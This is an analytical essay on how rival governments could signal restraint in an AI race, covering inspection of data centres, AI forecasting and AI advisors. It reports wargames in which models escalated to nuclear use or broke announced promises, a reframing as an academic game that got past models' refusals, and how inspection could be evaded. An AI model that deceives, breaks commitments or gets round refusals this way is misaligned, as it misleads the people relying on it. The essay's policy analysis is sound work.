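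Many players were too pessimistic. When holding back was the better choice, trustworthy players still raced in the first round 43% of the time. In one such situation, holding back earned an average of 91 cents, while racing earned only 65. Players who raced when they should have held back also learned less from a partner's cooperative move. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back.

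Presidents have more experience and better advice than students, but they have far more to lose than a dollar. The Purdue students also could not talk to each other. In Khan's experiment, half the participants could, and almost everyone who chatted held back. The two experiments' payoffs were too different for a direct comparison, but governments, unlike the Purdue students, can explain the sacrifices they make.

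### Reform at home as a signal

Political scientists have recently extended Kydd's reasoning to domestic policy. In December 1986, a year before the INF Treaty, Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. He then loosened censorship and legalised some private business. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, thought Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics.

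An arms cut is risky because its value depends on what the rival does next. Freeing a dissident has much the same consequences at home whatever Washington does, so a suspicious government can make a much bigger gesture. Suppose half of a government's payoff from a reform depends only on its own preferences and half depends on the rival's response. With the payoffs above, a trustworthy government that is certain it will be exploited averages 0.5 from reforming (half of 2 and half of −1) and 0.5 from refusing (half of 1 and half of 0). If more than half of the payoff is independent of the rival, the government reforms however little it trusts the other side. The signal then has no upper limit on its size, so the government no longer needs to choose exactly the right first step.

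A domestic reform may reveal little about a rival's foreign policy, and its meaning also depends on the audience. American officials warmed to Egypt's president Nasser in 1958 after he cracked down on Egyptian communists, even though the crackdown was not a liberal act.

Domestic AI safety rules could work as a signal, because a government's own citizens benefit from them even if the rival has no such rules. But strict rules can also slow a country's AI companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have backed away from ambitious proposals for fear of falling behind. Adopting strict AI rules is therefore riskier for a government than freeing a dissident, but it is also better evidence of how that government will behave in an AI race.

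### When reassurance fails in public

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) studied what happens when an attempt at reassurance becomes public. They started from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which rivals sometimes misread each other's actions. In their version, a side that thinks its rival raced last time can send a private message of reassurance, at some loss to itself.

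How much payoff the sender gives up to send the message matters here too. With the payoffs used earlier for that model (*g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1) and a sender that sees a 40% chance that its rival is bad, the message can prevent a conflict only if the sender gives up between 0.2 and 0.6, where a round of mutual restraint is worth 1. If the message requires giving up less, the sender races anyway after sending it, and if it requires more, no peaceful side sends it.

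Private messages make conflicts between peaceful sides rarer but no shorter. Each one lasts until one side mistakes the other's racing for restraint. If the chance of that is 5% per round, the average conflict lasts 20 rounds.

When a private message between rival governments leaks to the public, it can affect whether later governments cooperate. If both sides hold back after the leak, later governments can treat that success as a reason to keep cooperating, and peace may become permanent. But if a conflict follows, they may dismiss every new offer, and the conflict may never end. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that either outcome is possible even if leaks are rare. They prefer private channels unless institutions can help the public build on a first success.

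Players in this model remember only one earlier encounter and any public success or failure. Real governments have archives and can learn why an attempt failed, so permanent traps are probably less likely than in the model. Still, if the United States and China announced a pause in AI training and it collapsed within months, the next offer would be harder to believe than if the failed attempt had been secret.

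### What would count as a signal in AI?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty they identify, which Gorbachev did not face to the same degree, is that AI might bring so much power that any sacrifice made today looks trivial by comparison. In Kydd's model, a rival that puts the chance that the other side is trustworthy at 10% would need to see a gesture worth at least a fifth as much as the main decision. If the main decision is whether to dominate the world, hardly any gesture is that large.

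The other difficulty is that leaders change, and power may change their intentions, so a signal from the present government may reveal little about the intentions of whoever eventually controls the technology. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that doubt AI could bring such dominance, or that expect to catch up later. A modest increase in confidence might be enough to stop those rivals from attacking first.

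A signal of good intentions needs to be hard to fake as well as costly. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how difficult it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it stands for. Most of the things AI companies do to show restraint have trouble meeting one requirement or the other.

A company that delays a release loses customers and revenue. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report on costly signals in AI, uses the example of Anthropic, which held back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. But outsiders often cannot tell why a company is waiting. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, saying that it needed more safety tests, and released it in August. Outsiders would have seen much the same thing if the model had been unfinished. A developer can also keep using a model internally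 while the public waits, so a company that cares more about reaching superintelligence than about this year's sales could accept many such delays. Pausing training would set it back more, but outsiders would need access to confirm the pause.

Different audiences can even interpret the same restraint in opposite ways. By withholding their cryptographic methods, Anthropic and OpenAI kept them from criminals. But the companies had briefed the US government, so analysts in Beijing could reasonably worry that it had gained a new weapon.

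Companies can announce safety spending far more easily than outsiders can audit it. Baker and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superhuman AI, but *Fortune* reported the following year that the researchers had never received it. Companies can also relabel ordinary work as safety research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales. Moving chips from training to safety research would be a real sacrifice for a company trying to win a race, but outsiders cannot see how it divides its chips.

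AI companies can easily publish the instructions they give their models. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a long document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. Patell and Guest list writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into such documents as one option for restraint. Publication constrains a company a little, because critics can catch a public model breaking the published rules. But the company can give its own researchers, or an army, a different model with different instructions.

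Accepting outside auditors is riskier for a company, because they may learn trade secrets or find something embarrassing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. These were more convincing than a paid consultant's review, because a competitor has little reason to be lenient. But neither company had to show the other its unreleased models. An audit is a much stronger signal if the auditor can examine internal systems and publish the findings without the company's permission.

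Moonshot has accepted more scrutiny in one respect by releasing open-weight models. Foreign governments can test these models without its permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and the company cannot take them back. But releasing a model wins users, so a company with hostile plans might do it as readily as a peaceful one, while keeping a stronger model to itself.

This evidence is mainly about companies, but a foreign government may care more about the state behind them. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. A company's restraint would do little to reassure the Chinese government if the US government could take over the company's work.

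### Inspection by consent

Governments could go further and admit a rival's inspectors to their data centres. Inspectors measure capabilities, such as how many chips a site has and what they have been used for. A government's willingness to let them in is also evidence of its intentions, because a government that plans to break an agreement has more to hide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of peaceful governments would accept inspection, as would 20% of hostile ones, perhaps because they expected to hide a secret site. If America starts out 50% sure that China is peaceful, it should be 75% sure after China accepts, or 33% sure after China refuses. Refusal changes the estimate less because many peaceful governments would refuse too.

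Rivals would have good reasons to resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how the Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory held up arms control for years. The superpowers relied on satellites and other intelligence to check the agreements they reached in the early 1970s. Gorbachev's acceptance of on-site inspection in the INF Treaty was itself a signal of his intentions. In the United States, too, pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, because they feared losing trade secrets.

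Refusing inspection is more serious once a country has signed an agreement that requires it. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could then presume that the refusing country has violated the agreement, as they do under nuclear agreements.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think such fears explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they could use what they learn against the country. Katzke and Futerman apply this trade-off between transparency and security to AI, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe found that the trade-off is worst for technologies that have similar-looking military and civilian uses and are deeply integrated into both the military and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely to tell the uses apart, and they see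 more secrets when they do because the technology is so widespread.

Both problems make AI in general hard to inspect. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect, because it would need the very largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on its results. They also suggest training such systems well away from the computers that run military AI. Their view is optimistic, because companies can use the same chips to train a future superintelligence and to serve ordinary customers.

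### Can inspectors see less and still learn enough?

Several proposals would let inspectors check compliance without seeing a developer's models, data or code. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a developer first declares what it has used its chips for, preferably in a form that protects its secrets. Inspectors confirm that the declared work really produced the declared model, and run any agreed tests on it. They then check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done at known sites, and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather the evidence:

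| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and countries may need to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total computing from electricity use, and repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results match | Needs secure separate computers and unsolved technical work |
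| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and intercepts | Hard to show the evidence to others |

The methods are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues think countries could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need much less preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if countries need inspections soon. It also recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer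 unrelated secrets.

The same paper raises the possibility of using AI systems as inspectors. An AI system could read a developer's confidential material and tell the other side only whether the developer had followed the rules. Both governments would first have to trust that system, and neither would accept one that its rival might have secretly altered.

Inspectors might also miss smaller projects. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have been near the lower limit, since 2,000 chips could have completed it in roughly two months. If algorithms keep improving, a dangerous model may eventually need too few chips for inspectors to notice.

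Better protection for secrets would make inspection easier to accept, and would also make a rival's answer more informative. In the example above, suppose it raised the share of peaceful governments willing to accept inspection from 60% to 95%, while the share of hostile ones stayed at 20%. An acceptance would then raise America's confidence that its rival is peaceful from 50% to 83%, a little more than before. But a refusal would lower it to 6%, because a peaceful government would have almost no reason to refuse.

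## What could a well-informed AI advisor tell a leader?

A leader who can't get inspectors into a rival's data centres still has to decide whether to race, using whatever evidence outsiders can gather. A fully informed AI advisor, one that knew every truth, would know what the rival's leaders planned as well as how many chips they had. It could tell an American president whether Xi Jinping would hold back if America did, at least if Xi had made up his mind. The argument about AI advisors depends on better information being mostly alarming, because capabilities are easier to learn about than intentions, so it would not apply to an advisor that knew both completely.

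The argument must therefore be about an advisor limited to existing evidence. Even if such an advisor read every available customs record, satellite image, budget and speech, in every language, and reasoned well from all of them, it would still have to infer Xi's plans from clues.

### How much evidence would change a decision?

Suppose the president thinks there is a 30% chance that China is hostile, meaning it will race whatever America does. Suppose also that he will hold back only if that chance is below one ninth, the limit in the earlier example of a government that would lose four times as much by being exploited as it would gain from mutual restraint.

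A 30% chance of hostility means the odds that China is peaceful are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. At the limit of a one-ninth chance, the odds are 8 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a peaceful rival is to produce that evidence than a hostile one. So the president needs evidence with a ratio of 8 ÷ 2.33, or about 3.4.

A single clue about intentions is rarely that strong. The table shows the effect of independent clues that are each 1.5 times as likely if China is peaceful as if it is not.

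| Reassuring clues | Odds that China is peaceful | Chance that China is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| One | 3.5 to 1 | 22% |
| Two | 5.3 to 1 | 16% |
| Three | 7.9 to 1 | 11.3% |
| Four | 11.8 to 1 | 7.8% |

Three clues leave the chance of hostility just above the president's limit of 11.1%. If all three are news stories that rely on the same unnamed official, they provide little more evidence than one story would, and the chance stays near 22%.

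Clues can also point the other way. Suppose each clue looks reassuring 60% of the time if China is peaceful and 40% of the time if it is hostile, which gives the same ratio of 1.5. If China really is peaceful and an honest advisor collects ten independent clues, the president ends up below his limit only 38% of the time. With 40 clues, this rises to 79%.

Deception can make a clue worthless or even misleading. If a hostile government would give a reassuring sign, such as a friendly speech, 40% of the time without deception, and it fakes the sign in half of the remaining cases, it gives the sign 70% of the time. That is more often than a peaceful government does, so a friendly speech becomes slight evidence of hostility.

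Questions about a rival's capabilities can be much easier to settle than questions about its intentions. To use invented numbers, suppose the president sees a 30% chance that a site in Inner Mongolia contains a large AI data centre. A satellite image then shows rows of industrial cooling towers, which would appear in 95% of cases if the data centre were there and 1% if it were not. The image raises his estimate to 98%. Cooling towers are also much harder to fake than speeches.

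AI could still help with weak clues, because it can keep track of far more of them than human analysts can. In 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, recount that he had heard it from the Peruvian ambassador, who had heard it from his chef. The Navy judged the source unreliable and discarded the report. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that nobody should have based a strategic warning on a chef's word, but they object that an agency that discards weak reports one by one can't notice when several independent ones agree. An AI system could keep them all and check whether they are independent.

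### Can AI predict what governments will do?

AI forecasting has improved quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on questions from two quarters of a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the average of the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The models did worse when Lu asked for the forecast in the form of a story, even with the same news articles.

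A year later the gap had almost closed. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means that they did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question in each round:

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
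| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A president would need to know which systems to trust.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. A year earlier de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best models could not compete with the best people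 on social and political questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. In its work for clients, it has not found AI to be as good as its superforecasters, though it calls this a small sample. Its more important point is that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. In the spring 2026 round, for example, forecasters predicted how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in three months and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A leader in an AI race needs to know what a rival would do over years, in circumstances that may never arise.

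This progress still counts against the argument about advisors, which depends on AI improving estimates of capabilities more than estimates of intentions. A system that predicts a government's actions a few months ahead provides part of what matters about its intentions. But if it only matches professional forecasters, it gives a president little that he couldn't already get by hiring some. So far, AI forecasts are useful mainly because they are cheaper and faster, so officials can ask about hundreds of possible Chinese decisions every day.

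*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested AI models on the war that began in the Middle East in February 2026. It used 42 questions, set at 11 moments in the war's first days, whose answers could be checked later. The models' training had ended before the war began, and at each moment they saw only news that was already public. They were most reliable on economic effects and material constraints. They were less consistent on political signals and unstable leadership, such as the choice of a new supreme leader in Iran and the Iranian apology to neighbouring countries a few days later. They did, however, often reason from incentives and sunk costs rather than from rhetoric. With so few questions from one war, the study is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that physical matters are easier to judge than plans.

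### Reading leaders from their words

Researchers have also tried to predict political conduct from text. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) trained language models on news reports to forecast, up to three months ahead, whether armed conflicts would escalate or calm down. The news text sometimes signalled a change before longer-term trends did. The models learned which words tend to come before violence, which is useful to a government even if nobody can say what the fighters intended.

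*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave models descriptions of individual politicians and asked how each would vote. More information about a politician improved the predictions, but the models leaned towards the centre-left, and this bias also affected how well they kept to a politician's position when shown altered debates. The European Parliament suits this test because a member's national party is the main influence on their vote and researchers can check each prediction against the record. They could not check predictions about China's Politburo in the same way, because it publishes no votes.

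According to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, the CIA has built a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. This may help analysts think of possibilities. But a fluent conversation can feel like knowing someone, so the chatbot could also give them the kind of false confidence that Neville Chamberlain took from meeting Hitler.

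One wargame shows what such a simulation can miss. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had an off-the-shelf ChatGPT model play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside experts on Russia found the AI's conduct coherent and often realistic. It blocked a Norwegian boarding attempt with armed coast guard ships, then staged media footage and protested to the United Nations. But they also found it too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately, or showed the paranoia that the experts consider central to Russian strategy.

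Much of this came from the instructions, which penalised escalation and gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight but included nothing about Putin's own tolerance for risk. The model was also old by the time of the game. A newer one with a detailed profile of Putin would probably seem more realistic, but the profile would have to come from analysts, who may have misread him. The game's only standard of accuracy was what experts thought Russia would do.

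This lack of answers limits how far AI can improve. Developers can score a forecast about Tesla deliveries within months and use the score to build a better system, but they have no such score for whether China would honour a pause. Archives offer some answers, but a model's training data usually includes the outcomes. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably fix this.

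### Misleading the advisor

A rival that knows its opponent relies on an AI advisor can tailor evidence to mislead that advisor. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) describes three ways to mislead an analyst. An adversary can imitate someone else's habits, keep the evidence so muddled that the analyst never reaches a conclusion, or plant a pattern that supports a plausible but wrong one. The planted pattern is the most dangerous, because the analyst's confidence grows as the deception works. Dover similarly warns in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that even the most sophisticated AI systems remain highly vulnerable to manipulation.

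Small changes in wording can change how an AI model judges an event. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested how models classify violent events in West Africa. In the Nigerian reports, adding the word "unprovoked" changed the classification 21.1% of the time, and adding "using excessive force" changed it 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 4.4%, even though the facts of the event were the same. A foreign ministry could exploit this by testing a speech on commercial AI models and revising it until they rated it peaceful. A hawkish official in Washington could also exploit it when summarising Chinese actions for the president's AI advisor.

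It is not yet clear that AI could tell a leader when a rival is lying. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate and then reveal moves they have written in secret, so researchers can see who lied. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) asked a small language model to judge messages directly, and it called nearly half of them deceptive. If one message in 20 were a lie, at least nine in ten of those warnings would be false. The researchers then compared a player's proposals with the moves another system predicted. To apply that method to the AI race, an advisor would have to ask whether Beijing has reason to keep a promise, which again depends on what Beijing wants.

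### Advice in a crisis

An advisor may also have to recommend an action, and the evidence on how models do this is worrying. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own intention and then secretly chose an action. The actions ranged from surrender, at −95 points, to full nuclear war, at 1,000.

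The models predicted each other's moves fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Their worst mistakes came as a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it won none of them, but it won 75% of the games with one. In one of these, it chose a large nuclear campaign after 18 turns that opponents could interpret as bluffing and restraint. The simulation's random accidents then turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through.

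That failure matters for an AI race because leaders who think the race is nearly over face something like a deadline. A rival's past restraint is then weaker evidence of what it will do next, just when the president most wants to rely on that evidence.

None of the models in Payne's games chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. But the models were playing leaders in a contest they could win, which is different from advising someone who will live with the result. All three are also well behind the best systems of December 2026.

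Earlier experiments had found similar tendencies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis, and all tended to escalate and build up arms. In another experiment, models differed widely and were most aggressive when they played the United States. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models responding to a US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than human experts and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. A system that treats every opponent alike is not using information about their intentions, even if the president supplies plenty of it.

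The language of the question may also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?: Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) tested nine models in a fictional crisis between two countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language of the prompt. Several models had refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. If language changes the advice, leaders in Washington and Beijing could give the same model the same facts and receive different recommendations.

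### What honesty can add

An advisor without new intelligence can still improve a leader's decision by being clear about how little anyone knows. Intelligence agencies have often failed to do this. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16, or 4%, gave any numerical probability, and 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining the alternatives. Just one, a 1990 estimate about the crisis in the Soviet Union, gave numerical odds for more than two outcomes.

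Friedman and Zeckhauser also separate *likelihood*, the chance that something is true, from *confidence*, which depends on how much good evidence supports that estimate. An advisor might report a 30% chance that China is committed to racing, with low confidence because the evidence is mostly speeches. The president would then know that a little more evidence could change the estimate a lot, and so have reason to gather some before doing anything irreversible. If the advisor had high confidence in the same 30%, the president would gain much less by waiting.

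Numerical probabilities also make it harder for a leader to treat a frightening possibility as a fact. In their October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but did not say how likely this was. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the omission let policymakers concentrate on how terrible such weapons would be.

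An advisor can help as much by correcting the evidence behind a worst-case guess as by discovering something new. Suppose the president's 30% estimate that China is hostile rests partly on three alarming reports, each 1.5 times as likely if China is hostile as if it isn't, and the advisor shows that all three repeat one leak. Counting the leak once lowers the estimate to 16%. The president would then need reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 3.4.

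The advisor can also explain how America's own build-up looks from Beijing. Suppose the president thinks there is a 10% chance that China is hostile, then learns that China is building data centres quickly. If he assumes that a hostile China would certainly do this and a peaceful one would do it only 20% of the time, his estimate rises to 36%. But a peaceful government frightened by American data centres might build quickly 80% of the time, in which case the same news should raise his estimate only to 12%. The advisor can make this point without secret intelligence from Beijing, because the evidence that could frighten China's leaders is mostly American and public.

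An advisor could also suggest ways to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. The president's limit is one ninth because he expects to lose so much if he holds back alone. If that loss fell from four times the gain from mutual restraint to just over the gain itself, he could hold back at his original 30%. Better defences against cyberattack would reduce the loss, and so would close monitoring of Chinese data centres, if it gave America enough warning to resume before China was far ahead.

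### An advisor on each side

Even if both governments have honest advisors, letting the two systems talk would not reliably reveal whether either leader would hold back. An intent-aligned advisor is honest with the leader it serves, but a hostile leader could tell it to deceive the other side. An advisor that is honest with everyone can still be wrong, because its leader has lied to it or later changes course. Published instructions for the model, discussed earlier as a possible signal of restraint, do not solve this, since a government can run a different version in private.

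In the example above, suppose a peaceful China's advisor would always promise restraint. For that promise to be trustworthy enough, the president needs to believe that a hostile China could produce it no more than 29% of the time. That limit might be achievable if both sides could examine the advisors and knew what each leader had told them, but it is much too optimistic if a leader can simply order the advisor to make the promise.

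Models also differ in how often they keep their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises that language models made in eight games of Diplomacy each. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share and Kimi-K2 the largest, with no clear relation to model size. In Payne's simulated crises, models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did so 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. A government that tested a rival's advisor on small matters could therefore come to trust it shortly before it became unreliable.

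Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up escalation. A game between two copies of Claude, which rated as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 6 and lasted all 40 turns. With one game for each pairing, it is hard to tell whether credibility or the model's character determined how fast the games escalated.

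American and Chinese AI advisors could at least compare what each side thinks it has seen, since mistakes do less lasting damage when both sides know about them. If the American system had concluded that China began a secret training run in March, the Chinese system could offer electricity records that showed otherwise. They would mostly be comparing evidence about capabilities, so outsiders could check part of it, and neither government would have to take the other's word about its plans.

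### Why a loyal advisor might still say "race"

Even excellent advice can lead to a race. With the president's original estimate of 30%, and assuming that a peaceful China would hold back, restraint is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. An advisor that shares the president's goals should tell him to race, even though it thinks China is probably peaceful.

China's advisor may make the same calculation about America, and both governments would then race even though both would have preferred mutual restraint. Both advisors would have served their leaders faithfully and read the evidence correctly. A good advisor would point out that both sides are stuck and suggest ways to build trust, such as a limited first step or an offer of inspection. Until one of these worked, it would still have to advise the president to keep racing.

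Some leaders would want to race even if they trusted their rival completely. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suppose a leader thinks the benefit of winning is as large as the harm of disaster. He then does better by building superintelligence whenever the risk of losing control is below 50%. His citizens, and everyone else who would suffer from the disaster, might find a 20% risk intolerable. An advisor loyal only to him could tell him the exact risk and still recommend taking it.
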